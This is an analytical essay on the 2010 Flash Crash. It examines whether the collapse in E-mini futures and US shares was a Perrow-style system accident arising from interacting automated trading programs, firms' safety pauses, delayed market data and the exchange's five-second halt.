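# The 2010 Flash Crash as a system accident among automated trading strategies

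## What happened on 6 May 2010, and what would make it a system accident

The Flash Crash was a sudden collapse and recovery of US share and futures prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The main indexes, already down on the day, lost more than another 5% within about five minutes and recovered most of it almost as quickly. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) puts the fall in market value at $1 trillion. No news in those minutes could account for it. The federal agencies that oversee futures markets and share trading, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together. Their staffs released preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September, according to the dates on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

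Automated programs did much of the trading that afternoon, and people still disagree about their role in the crash. Some look for a party whose conduct brought the market down. Others think many programs, each acting sensibly, together produced a result nobody had chosen. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of how the market worked.

### The market in which the crash began

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, the live list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A limit order sets the worst price a trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price yet. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against the orders waiting in the book.

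Liquidity is a market's capacity to absorb an order without a large price change. In an invented example, buyers are waiting to buy 500 contracts at 1,143.00, 300 at 1,142.75 and 400 at 1,142.50. A market order to sell 1,000 contracts uses up the first two prices and part of the third, and the price drops by half a point. If the order book is thin, with buyers for only 50 contracts at each price, the same order uses up twenty prices, and the price drops by 4.75 points to 1,138.25.

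The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It trades only on Globex, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic platform. The contract's holder receives any rise in the index by a set date and pays any fall. One E-mini is worth $50 times the index, so at that afternoon's prices each contract represented roughly $55,000 of shares. A fund that owns shares can hedge against a fall by selling E-minis, because gains on the futures offset losses on the shares. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that Globex fills orders at the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first. Everyone can see how many contracts are waiting at the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices, but not whose they are.

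E-mini traders carry no official labels, so Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. Fundamental buyers and sellers end the day with a net position of at least 15% of what they traded; most are probably institutions investing for the longer term. Market makers buy and sell all day and hold little, making money by bridging the time between a seller's arrival and a buyer's. High-frequency traders do the same much faster. Kirilenko and colleagues gave this label to the 16 busiest intermediary accounts. Over the three days before the crash, about 15 of them were active each day and accounted for 34% of the volume, while about 189 market makers accounted for 10%. Neither group had any duty to keep quoting prices when trading became turbulent.

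Cross-market arbitrageurs also matter because they link the Chicago and New York markets. When the E-mini becomes slightly cheap compared with the shares in the index, they buy the E-mini and simultaneously sell either the shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose own shares trade on an exchange) that tracks the same index. They profit from the price difference, and their trades carry selling pressure from Chicago to New York.

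With these participants, heavy selling alone can crash a market. Kirilenko and colleagues draw on a model by the economists Huang and Wang, in which staying in the market continuously costs intermediaries money, so they keep too little capacity to absorb a rare rush of orders. When sellers overwhelm that capacity, the intermediaries buy more only after the price has dropped far enough to pay them for the risk. The E-mini figures fit this model, since the intermediaries' combined net holdings never passed 6,000 contracts over the four days studied, which included 6 May.

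### The afternoon in Eastern time

On 6 May 2010, investors feared that Greece would default, and the price of insuring Greek government debt jumped. By 2:00 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, had lost 161 points, or 1.5%. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes it as a significant but not extraordinary down day up to that point, though measures of expected volatility were climbing steadily.

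At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. The agencies did not name the company, but according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed of Overland Park, Kansas.

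The published version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues quotes the final joint report but adds a label that wrongly puts 2:32 in Central time. The CFTC and SEC staffs wrote in May that all their times were Eastern and that the hedging seller entered the market at around 2:32. The crash was already over by 2:32 Central time, which was 3:32 in New York.

For some minutes, high-frequency traders, other intermediaries, fundamental buyers and arbitrageurs absorbed the selling. Prices, already falling, began to plunge between 2:40 and 2:41. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day.

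At that second the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The halt is designed to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. Each order that executes can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. If the latest trade would start a chain that moved the price beyond a fixed range, six index points for the E-mini, the software pauses the market. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing executes, and an auction then sets the reopening price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and prices steadied and soon began to rise. By 2:53 the E-mini had risen from a low of 1,056 to 1,118.

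Individual shares were still in trouble. Most had followed the indexes down, and about 86% of securities never traded as much as 10% below their 2:40 price. The rest fell further. Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, reached its low at 2:47:15, well after the E-mini had turned, and was then 36% below its 2:40 price. Some securities traded at one cent because market sell orders had used up every serious bid and reached stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers post to satisfy a formal duty to quote and never expect anyone to take. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 levels, and exchanges later cancelled them. Exchange-traded funds made up about 70% of the securities that had fallen that far.

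The selling program finished at around 2:51. It had sold more than half of its contracts after the halt, while the market was rising. By 3:08 the E-mini was close to its level before the plunge and most shares had returned to ordinary prices. The Dow, which had touched 9,872.57, closed at 10,520.32, down 3.2% on the day. The staffs found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, though in May they would not rule these out completely.

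### Perrow's terms

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea of a system accident after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, he distinguishes such accidents from the far more common kind in which a component fails.

In a component failure accident, one or two parts break and the damage spreads along a path that an engineer could have predicted. Something close to a market example occurred at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, on 1 August 2012, when dormant code in its systems became active and sent out millions of erroneous orders. Min and Borch report that the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Other traders were affected, but the source of the fault was clear.

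A system accident, which Perrow also calls a normal accident, arises when several failures, perhaps all small, interact in a way that designers and operators did not foresee. The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four on its own. Checking parts one at a time offers little protection against such accidents. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a survey from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, attributes this partly to the number of possible combinations. A system of 100 parts has 100 possible single failures but nearly four million possible combinations of four.

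Two properties make a system prone to this. One is complex interactions, which Perrow, as quoted by Min and Borch, describes as "unfamiliar sequences, or unplanned and unexpected sequences" that operators cannot see or cannot quickly understand. On the afternoon of 6 May, a fund company hedged in Chicago, arbitrageurs passed the selling pressure to New York, market makers in individual securities pulled back, and a small investor with a stop-loss order on an exchange-traded fund sold it for next to nothing. Nobody designed that sequence, and a person watching any one stage could hardly have guessed the others.

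Tight coupling is a link between parts so fast or rigid that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. In markets, the clearest example is arbitrage between futures and shares. Min and Borch describe how a price change at the Chicago exchange's data centre in Aurora, Illinois, moves prices in the stock exchanges' New Jersey data centres within milliseconds, about the time a signal takes to travel there.

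A system can have one of these properties without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, because nobody can hold back the water while they decide what to do, but its failures are easy to follow. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but a missing lecturer rarely causes wider failure because there is time to find another. Perrow worries about systems that have both properties, and he mentions global financial markets as a possible recent example.

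Perrow also writes that in the purest system accident "no one did anything seriously wrong". That is a demanding condition, and whether 6 May meets it depends on the evidence. His theory does not fit perfectly in another respect, because he writes about failures that interact, whereas a trading program that sells into a falling market may be working exactly as its owner intended. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions among parts that have not failed. Their account probably describes a market of individually reasonable programs better.

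### Cause, fault and fragility

Arguments about the Flash Crash often conflate what caused it, who was at fault, and why the market was so fragile.

The usual test of a cause is whether the event would have happened without it. Such a "but-for" cause can be innocent. There might have been no crash that afternoon without the selling program, but that does not mean the fund company did wrong. Funds ordinarily hedge, and Waddell & Reed said in May, as CNNMoney reported, that it had not intended to disrupt the market. Culpability depends on what people knew or intended, what care they took, and which rules they broke, so a trader who placed deceptive orders that day would be at fault even if prices would have fallen just as far without them.

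Fragility concerns the state of the market before the trigger. Accident researchers draw a similar distinction between active failures, which trigger an accident, and latent conditions, which can be present for years before they help to cause one. SINTEF takes this distinction from the psychologist James Reason. In the E-mini, possible latent conditions include a thin order book and intermediaries who were free to leave the market. There is some evidence that the trigger was not enough without them. The CFTC and SEC staffs noted that the same seller and others had carried out hedges of similar size before, and those had not ended in a crash. Perrow complains that investigators seldom look at such cases. He says they blame the conditions they find at an accident without checking plants where the same conditions were present and no accident happened.

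There are three rival explanations of the crash, and two of them were in print the day after the date of the final joint report. One blames a single culprit. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) carried the headline "One big, bad trade", which fits this explanation, though a bad trade need not be a blameworthy one. Supporters of this explanation have blamed different parties, including high-frequency traders and, from 2015, Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US authorities accused of spoofing, or trying to mislead others by placing orders he meant to cancel.

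On the same day, 1 October, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) drew the opposite lesson from the same findings in his statement *Crash Cart*, saying "there was no one culprit". He then described nervous markets, vanishing liquidity and a single sale of 75,000 contracts that sent the markets into shock. Someone who gives the no-culprit answer can therefore accept that there was a trigger, while denying that finding it means finding somebody to blame. Min and Borch also belong in this group, since they read the crash as a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

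The remaining answer is that someone acted wrongly and contributed to the crash, but that this conduct could have led to a crash only in a fragile market. Its proponents have more to prove than those of the other answers, because they must show that the conduct was wrong, that prices would have held up better without it, and that a sturdier market would have absorbed it.

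## How the selling program and high-frequency traders amplified each other

A feedback loop may explain how sensible trading programs could bring a market down together without a culprit. In their final report, the CFTC and SEC staffs described such a loop between the fund company's selling program and the high-frequency traders who bought from it. The loop depends on the decision to make the program sell faster as trading volume rose.

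### The loop step by step

The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute. The idea is that heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, so a seller who keeps to a small share of the volume should not move the price much. In *Flash Crash Conference*, a speech given a year after the crash, Durkin, then chief operating officer of the exchange's owner, called this a common way to soften the impact of large orders. According to the staffs, this program ignored both price and time, so it did not slow down when the market fell, and no schedule spread the order over the afternoon. The TRADE's *Mixed signals on 6 May* noted that it did in 20 minutes what might normally take five hours.

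High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, but they wanted to hold few contracts and soon resold them. Longer-term buyers were scarce, and much of what these firms sold went to other high-frequency traders, who were just as eager to resell. The staffs compared this to a game of hot potato. Suppose the program sells 100 contracts to firm A, which sells them to firm B, which sells them to firm C. The exchange records a volume of 300 contracts, and the program's rule counts all of them, although none of the three firms wants to keep the 100.

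In a hypothetical case, the market trades 20,000 contracts in a minute, which sets the program's target for the next minute at 1,800. If resale alone then raises volume to 60,000, the target rises to 5,400. The program now sells three times as fast, though no new buyer has arrived. The extra contracts go to the same intermediaries, whose reselling can raise volume again.

The loop can keep growing only if traders resell contracts very quickly or the program has a higher percentage target. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading within the minute, counting the first sale. Selling *s* extra contracts then adds *m* × *s* to volume and raises the next target by 0.09 × *m* × *s*. The extra selling grows each minute only if 0.09 × *m* exceeds 1, so *m* must be above about 11. If each contract changes hands only five times, each round of extra selling is 45% as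 large as the one before, and the loop fades. To raise volume from 20,000 to 60,000 by trading only the program's 1,800 contracts, traders would have to resell each one about 22 times, which is well above the threshold. In a simulation study republished by HackerNoon, raising the percentage did deepen the crash, within a certain range.

High-frequency traders did resell contracts frantically, at least briefly. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds to 2:45:27, about half of all volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This is the best evidence of hot-potato trading, but the burst ended just one second before the exchange's five-second halt. Because the selling program based its selling rate on volume over the previous minute, it had little time to respond to the burst while prices were still falling.

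### What the account records show

The best evidence about the high-frequency traders comes from the study by Kirilenko and colleagues. They used the exchange's confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which show the accounts on both sides, the time to the second, and which side was aggressive. An aggressive order executes immediately against a passive order, one already waiting in the book.

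An account counted as an intermediary, whether a high-frequency trader or a slower market maker, if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash, ended those days with positions averaging no more than 5% of its volume, and stayed close to those positions throughout each day. The test did not require the same accounts to keep their holdings small on 6 May.

The high-frequency traders' combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers' never exceeded 1,500. A program selling 1,800 contracts a minute to high-frequency traders alone would bring them to 4,000 in a little over two minutes. Shortly before the trading halt, the high-frequency traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices dropped much further as they sold. The market makers kept what they had bought until after the halt.

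During the fall, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, close to the 35,000 that the program sold in the same period. Most of this excess went to accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues call opportunistic traders. This mixed group probably includes the cross-market arbitrageurs, who could carry larger positions in Chicago because they were selling in New York. In *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer what they call suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down during the crash. If it did, a large seller in Chicago would have had to rely on buyers there alone, which would help explain how there could be so much trading when so few people were willing to hold the contracts.

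Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the high-frequency traders changed their behaviour as prices fell. For each second, they related the change in the group's holdings to price changes in that second and in each of the 20 seconds before it, allowing for how much the group already held and had just bought or sold. In simplified form, the equation is:

Δy(t) = α + φ Δy(t−1) + δ y(t−1) + Σ βᵢ Δp(t−i) + error, with *i* running from 0 to 20

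Here *y* is the group's holdings in contracts and *p* is the price in ticks. A tick is the smallest price step, a quarter of an index point. Each β is the number of contracts the group tended to add for a one-tick rise *i* seconds earlier. The researchers then let all the coefficients differ during the fall and the rebound, and checked whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

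In normal trading, when the price fell by one tick, high-frequency traders sold about 31 contracts in the same second, while market makers bought about 15, as intermediaries are expected to. During the fall on 6 May, only one of the 21 price coefficients for high-frequency traders differed significantly from normal. Market makers' purchases shrank to about one contract per tick, and they tended to sell in the second after a drop. High-frequency traders' behaviour did change in the rebound, when they sold as prices rose.

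This result supports the explanation that the crash came from an interaction between trading habits and market conditions. The same habits had not caused a crash on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. If traders kept to them on Thursday, the difference must lie largely in that day's conditions, such as a very large one-way seller and a thinning order book. This explanation doesn't require a malfunctioning program or a new predatory strategy.

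However, the statistics are weaker than "did not change" might suggest. The estimate for the crash is so imprecise that the same-second response could have been nearly 50% stronger or weaker without the test detecting the difference. The equation also accounts for only about 2% of the second-to-second variation in the group's holdings. The records cover only completed trades, so they don't show whether these firms cancelled orders that would otherwise have supported the price.

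High-frequency traders could do harm even without changing their behaviour. On the three earlier days, they accounted for 34% of aggressive selling at the best available buy price, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold there before that price dropped and only 15% of the first 100 sold aggressively at the new, lower price. This pattern fits what economists call stale-quote sniping, in which a fast trader takes the last orders at a price before slower traders can withdraw them. When about 500 contracts are waiting at the best price and more just below, sniping makes a quarter-point drop happen sooner. By 2:45:28 the whole book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, so the usual amount of aggressive selling could fill all the buy orders at several price levels, with each drop prompting more selling.

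Opportunistic traders did this too. Over the whole of 6 May, their share of those last 100 contracts rose from 21% to 34%, while that of high-frequency traders fell to 39%. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from their equation, because prices and holdings affect each other. Their result also does not settle whether the firms were at fault, since a firm can be careless in running a routine strategy if it could have foreseen what that strategy would do in a thin market.

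### The dispute over how the program traded

On the day the report was officially released, CME Group (2010) disputed the selling program's role in the loop. CME, which owns the exchange and had an interest in defending its market, called the fund company's orders a legitimate hedge. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and that the company had sold more than half of them while prices were rising. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest, the company had made less than 5% of all sales.

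The 1.3% figure is a poor measure of the program's effect. Hot-potato trading inflates total volume because the same contract counts again each time somebody resells it, whereas the program only sold. It sold 35,000 contracts before the halt, while intermediaries would together hold no more than 6,000.

The program's selling during the recovery is weaker evidence than CME Group suggested. The program sold about 2,600 contracts a minute before the halt and roughly 7,000 a minute afterwards. This shows that a market with willing buyers could absorb the faster selling, but it doesn't show that the slower selling did no damage while buyers were disappearing.

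The figure of less than 5% is harder to dismiss. The program's one-minute delay may partly explain it. In the invented example, the program follows its rule exactly but sells 1,800 contracts in a minute when the market trades 60,000, a share of only 3%. For the delay alone to keep the share below 5% throughout those three and a half minutes, however, volume would have had to stay at least 1.8 times its level a minute earlier. That could happen in a panic, but the program may also have been selling less than its target.

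Nanex, a market-data firm that had been investigating the crash independently, examined trading data from Waddell & Reed, which Barclays certified as authentic. It concluded, as aiCIO reported, that Waddell & Reed's selling program was "very well behaved" and stopped completely when prices dropped sharply. Nanex blamed the firms that bought the program's contracts and resold them aggressively in bursts of 2,000 or more. According to Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*, Nanex had suggested in September that a sale of $125 million of E-minis at 2:42, followed almost instantly by a sale of exchange-traded funds, triggered the sell-off. If the plunge was under way by 2:41, those sales cannot have started it, though they may have made it worse.

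Nanex also argued, as Kirilenko and colleagues note, that the seller never submitted marketable orders, meaning orders that could execute immediately. If so, the program always waited for buyers and never used up the buy orders supporting the price. It would still have supplied the contracts that others resold, but the resellers would have pushed prices down directly. Menkveld and Yueshen contradict Nanex's claim, because they found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which always trade against waiting orders. The other half were limit orders, which also execute immediately if a buyer is already offering an acceptable price, so some of these may have taken liquidity from the market too. At least half of the program's orders therefore took liquidity.

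The two sides also disagreed about whether the program responded to price. In *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade*, Flood reported that the algorithm belonged to the fund company's broker, Barclays Capital. People close to the trade said it had often handled much larger orders without trouble, and Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, told Flood that the trading data clearly showed it taking price into account. The CFTC replied that it had interviewed both the fund company and the broker and was confident in its description. Both sides could be partly right because, as The TRADE pointed out, a user can override an algorithm's default price setting. The software may have been able to react to price without doing so that afternoon. If the program did react, the magazine added, little about the trade was unusual except its size, and the market's inability to absorb it would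 be the more important issue.

Roughly a fifth of the 5% plunge happened too quickly for this loop to operate. Durkin said that at around 2:45, just before the halt, the E-mini dropped 12.75 points in about half a second as several participants sold. The last six points of that drop happened in five milliseconds, on about 400 contracts of stop orders. The selling program may have helped to exhaust the buyers beforehand, but it based its selling on the previous minute's volume and so could not have responded within that half-second.

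Most of the staffs' account is well supported. Nobody in the dispute denies that the fund company sold on a huge scale, and the trading records confirm that high-frequency traders bought, kept very little and resold. Nanex emphasized the reselling even more than the regulators did. It is less certain that higher volume made the program sell faster while prices were falling, which would complete the feedback loop. That claim rests mainly on the staffs' description of the program's rule, and CME Group's figure of less than 5% gives some reason to think the program held back.

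Without that link, the crash began as a chain of events in which a large seller sold intermediaries more contracts than they were willing to hold, and the intermediaries traded them among themselves and sold into a falling market. Programs following ordinary rules would still have interacted to cause the crash, but the amount the selling program sold would matter much more than its volume target.

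## How prudent safeguards withdrew liquidity at the same moment

Buy orders for the E-mini had been dwindling since the morning. According to the joint report's summary, reproduced in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the buy orders waiting in the order book were worth nearly $6 billion early that day. By 2:30, before the selling program started, they had fallen to $2.65 billion. At 2:45:28 the remaining orders, for fewer than 1,050 contracts, were worth about $58 million. SPY still had about a quarter of its morning depth.

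These totals don't show how many buy orders sellers had filled and how many buyers had withdrawn. But large trading firms told the CFTC and SEC staffs that many automated systems had stopped trading, often because of the firms' own automatic rules for pausing or limiting trading. The staffs place the main wave of pauses, in individual shares, at about 2:45, when the E-mini had already lost 5%. The pauses therefore better explain why shares such as Procter & Gamble kept falling after the futures had begun to recover than why the first plunge happened.

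### Pauses after a large price move

Many firms program their systems to stop trading when prices move beyond a set threshold. A market maker quoting prices in hundreds of stocks can lose a lot of money in seconds if its program is using a wrong price or doesn't account for recent news. Pausing costs the firm a few minutes of profit but gives its staff time to check for these problems.

On 6 May the fall in prices crossed many firms' thresholds for pausing trading at nearly the same time. Suppose ten firms are each bidding for 1,000 shares, and each will pause once the price has fallen by between 4% and 5%. After a 3% fall they are still bidding for 10,000 shares in total, but by the time the fall reaches 5% they have all withdrawn. Each pause leaves fewer buy orders, so continued selling pushes the price closer to the next firm's threshold.

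Firms took longer to resume trading than to stop. According to the staffs' summary in MarketWatch, they first had to work out whether the prices were real, how much they had lost, and whether their systems could handle the volume. So many kinds of securities had fallen together that some firms feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some returned with smaller orders or worse prices, and a significant number left the market completely. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

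Firms also worried that exchanges would cancel trades made at extreme prices, a practice that protects investors from errors. A firm might buy a share for $15 that was worth $40 a few minutes earlier, then resell it for $35. If the exchange cancels only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, the purchase is canceled but the sale stands. The firm has then sold a share it does not own, and may have to pay $40 to replace it. The exchanges did choose 60% that day, but firms deciding whether to buy during the crash could not have known what the threshold would be.

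### Data-integrity checks

High-frequency firms trade on fast data feeds that they buy directly from each exchange. Their programs compare these feeds with a slower public feed that combines prices from all the exchanges, and stop trading if the prices disagree, because the data may be false. In *Testimony of James J. Angel* (2010), Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, told US senators that firms that detect a fault in their data "do the rational thing" and stop trading until they understand it.

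On 6 May, the New York Stock Exchange's direct feeds were late by only about 0.008 seconds on average, but Min and Borch report that its public data for several shares lagged by more than 20 seconds on average. Firms were therefore trading on almost current prices and checking them against old ones, and a program that detected only the mismatch could not tell which feed was wrong.

This delay matters most when prices are moving quickly. In the 15 seconds before the exchange halted trading, the E-mini fell 1.7%. If a $40 share falls at that speed, a price that is 20 seconds old will be about 90 cents too high. In a quiet minute, the same delay might make a difference of a cent or nothing. The check is therefore most likely to stop a firm from trading during a rapid fall, when its price threshold is likely to stop it too. Having both safeguards protects the firm better, but the market is likely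 to lose its orders in the same conditions whether the firm has one safeguard or both.

### Position limits

A position limit caps what a firm may hold. High-frequency traders kept their inventories small, which had the same effect in practice. A limit can also stop a firm from trading when its overall risk is low, such as an arbitrageur whose E-mini purchases and SPY sales offset each other. Market makers agree their limits with the clearing firms that guarantee their trades, and a large holding on either exchange can use up a limit even if a holding elsewhere offsets it.

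Normally prices swing in both directions, which lets arbitrageurs close their positions almost as fast as they open them. On 6 May Chicago led prices down for several minutes without a break. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, suggest that arbitrageurs kept buying E-minis and selling SPY until they reached their limits. An unusual price gap during the recovery fits this explanation. For about three minutes from shortly after 2:46:30, SPY was more expensive than the E-mini, at times by five index points ($250 a contract) or more. To profit from the gap, an arbitrageur had to buy E-minis and sell SPY, which was the position a firm at its limit already held. The gap may have lasted until traders with spare capacity arrived. This is conjecture, since firms could also have seen the gap and chosen to stay out.

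### Stop-loss orders

While the safeguards described so far remove buyers, a stop-loss order adds a seller. It lets an investor limit a loss without watching the market all day. Nobody else can see the order until it triggers, so no investor can tell how many others have chosen a similar price.

Suppose a share last traded at $20.00, and buyers are bidding for 300 shares at each of $19.90, $19.80 and $19.70. The next bid is for 100 shares at $18.00, and below that there is only a stub quote of one cent. Three investors have stop-loss orders for 300 shares each, at $19.90, $19.80 and $19.70.

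Someone sells 100 shares at $19.90. This triggers the first stop-loss order, which sells 200 shares at $19.90 and 100 at $19.80. That triggers the second, which sells 200 at $19.80 and 100 at $19.70. The third then sells 200 at $19.70 and its last 100 at $18.00. The price has fallen by two dollars, instead of the ten cents it would have fallen without the stop-loss orders.

Now suppose that market makers had placed two-thirds of the buy orders at the top three prices, and their safeguards have just withdrawn them. Buy orders for only 100 shares remain at each price. The opening sale uses up the order at $19.90, and the first stop-loss order uses up those at $19.80, $19.70 and $18.00. The other two stop-loss orders, for 600 shares, sell at one cent a share.

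On 6 May, dealers who usually fill small investors' orders themselves began sending most of them to the public exchanges, according to the staffs' summary, so the orders arrived as buyers were leaving. Stop orders also affected the E-mini during the half-second drop that Durkin described.

### Whether late data drove firms out

The joint report treated late data as a minor factor. Min and Borch cite a footnote in which the staffs wrote that pauses triggered by data checks had not played "a dominant role", which does not rule out a smaller one. Angel disagreed, saying that firms that noticed the data problems stopped buying, while investors who had not noticed kept selling to the few buyers left. He was a director of Direct Edge, a stock exchange operator, but told the senators he was speaking for himself.

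Aldrich and colleagues found a different delay, in reports of SPY trades that dealers and private trading venues had completed off the exchanges. These trades made up 18% of SPY's volume that day. From 2:42:45, some of the reported prices fell behind the market, and old and current prices alternated in the public data with nothing to tell them apart. The delay grew steadily until 2:46:18, when it reached 90 seconds, the longest the rules then allowed, and the late reports began to carry an "out of sequence" label.

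To see how unusual this was, the researchers divided 34 trading days into quarter-second intervals and counted those in which SPY's highest and lowest reported prices differed by more than 50 cents. They found 878 on 6 May, all after the delay began. Six of the other days had one each, and the remaining 27 had none.

The public data were clearly bad, but that does not show that any firm stopped trading because of them. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge this and call their observations about the delay's implications "preliminary and tenuous". Trading may have become so fast that some firms fell behind with their reports, which would make the delay a symptom of the crash. The timing is also evidence against the delay as the trigger, because by the staffs' account the plunge was under way at 2:41, more than a minute and a half before the reports began to lag.

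A symptom can still make things worse. Angel gives the example of the 1929 crash, when heavy trading made the ticker tape that printed share prices run hours late. The delay added to the panic because investors did not know whether their orders had gone through, or at what price. Late data could have worked the same way on 6 May, by driving buyers out of a market that was already falling.

Later accounts give the data problem more weight than the 2016 draft does. Min and Borch cite a 2017 version of the study for the view that the problem was a critical part of the crash. They also quote the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who writes that failed data checks might have shut down many share-trading systems and led to the disorder that followed. If so, he says, "individually prudent, rule-bound behavior" produced collective turmoil. The evidence that could settle the question is private, because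 only the firms know which data feeds their programs relied on and what made the programs stop.

MacKenzie's argument applies to both data checks and pauses after large price moves. The evidence for the pauses is better because firms described them to the investigators. Min and Borch generalise the argument, claiming that practices that make one firm more reliable can, in some conditions, make the market less stable.

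Their fieldwork includes an example of such a practice. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the undersea cables through which Tyler Capital, a London trading firm, monitored its program at the Chicago exchange. The program could still trade, and the firm had a slower way to monitor it, but staff decided that this was not safe enough. Within half an hour they used the kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders. The decision was careful, and the departure of one medium-sized firm does little harm to a market. If many firms had depended on the same cables and followed the same policy, the market would have lost them all at the same time.

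Min and Borch suggest that regulators consider stronger duties for market makers to keep trading in turbulent periods, though they do not want firms to give up their safeguards. Specialists on the New York Stock Exchange's trading floor once had to buy in a falling market, and the few who remained in 2010 reduced some of the turmoil on 6 May. Duties elsewhere can be much lighter. In 2021 the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME Amsterdam excused them in extreme volatility. However, a strict duty could force a firm to trade on prices it has good reason to distrust.

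### The five-second halt

Angel proposed dealing with bad data another way, by slowing the whole market until the data caught up. When a market maker pauses on its own, its buy orders disappear while others keep selling, but a pause by the exchange also stops the selling and lets new buy orders collect before trading resumes.

The five-second halt in the E-mini stopped all trading in the contract because it traded nowhere else. The New York Stock Exchange also paused trading in individual shares, and did so much more often from about 1:00, but those shares could still trade on other exchanges. Min and Borch conclude that the New York pauses did nothing to relieve the market's distress.

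The CFTC and SEC staffs credited the Chicago halt with easing the selling and giving buyers time to return. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, which widens when intermediaries are nervous, offers some support for this. *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee*, from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, says that CFTC staff saw the gap return quickly to normal after the halt.

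Aldrich and colleagues doubt that the halt caused the recovery. By their account, prices kept falling when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and began to rise only about 15 seconds later, just as the late SPY reports stopped for a few seconds. Perhaps the halt led the firms behind those reports to pause, which cleared the old prices from the public data and brought buyers back. In that case the halt helped only indirectly. They also suggest that the "out of sequence" labels may have prompted the recovery, but in their own timeline the labels appeared half a minute after prices began to rise. The staffs place the E-mini's low before the halt, which leaves a shorter delay to explain.

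Their more telling evidence shows that the halt, whatever it did for the E-mini, did not quickly restore the link between Chicago and New York. Before the halt, SPY orders on Nasdaq adjusted within 7 or 8 milliseconds of a price change in the E-mini. For about eight minutes after it, the researchers found no such response, and the usual pattern did not return until roughly 2:55.

The halt interrupted the chain of stop-loss orders, as its designers intended. It is much harder to tell whether it brought buyers back, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without it, and a safeguard that acts only after an extreme fall will sometimes come just before a rebound that would have happened anyway. A longer pause might not have been better. The market-wide halts that existed in 2010 did not trigger on 6 May, but Angel believed that a slightly earlier and steeper crash would have closed the market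 for an hour. He warned that the public might then have blamed the fall on terrible news from Greece and sold even more when trading resumed.

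## Simulated markets that crash without a culprit

Researchers cannot rerun 6 May, but they can run experiments on artificial markets called agent-based models. These are computer programs in which simulated traders each follow their own rules for buying and selling, and their combined actions determine the market price. The rules usually include some randomness, so researchers repeat each experiment many times and count the crashes.

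A simulated market can show whether a given set of trading rules is enough to produce a crash. If it crashes even though no program malfunctions and no trader deceives anyone, a crash does not need a culprit. Showing that real traders followed those rules would require other evidence.

### A market with three traders

Aldrich and colleagues built a very small model of this kind, with one asset and three traders. Two are high-frequency traders, and the third represents everyone else in the market.

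In each period the program picks one trader to act. The ordinary trader has a 40% chance of trading one contract immediately at the best available price, and a 60% chance of adding an order for one contract to the order book. It is as likely to buy as to sell, and it ignores recent price changes.

If the price has fallen by at least two ticks over two periods, a fast trader sells to every buyer at the best price. It then offers one contract for sale at that price and bids for one contract a tick lower. After a two-tick rise, it does the reverse. Otherwise, it acts like an ordinary trader.

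Suppose the price slips one tick at a time from 4,000 to 3,998. A fast trader sells to all the buyers at 3,998 and bids 3,997. The best price is now a tick lower, so the other fast trader also sees a two-tick fall and sells at 3,997. The two can keep passing contracts back and forth as the price falls, much like the hot-potato trading in the E-mini.

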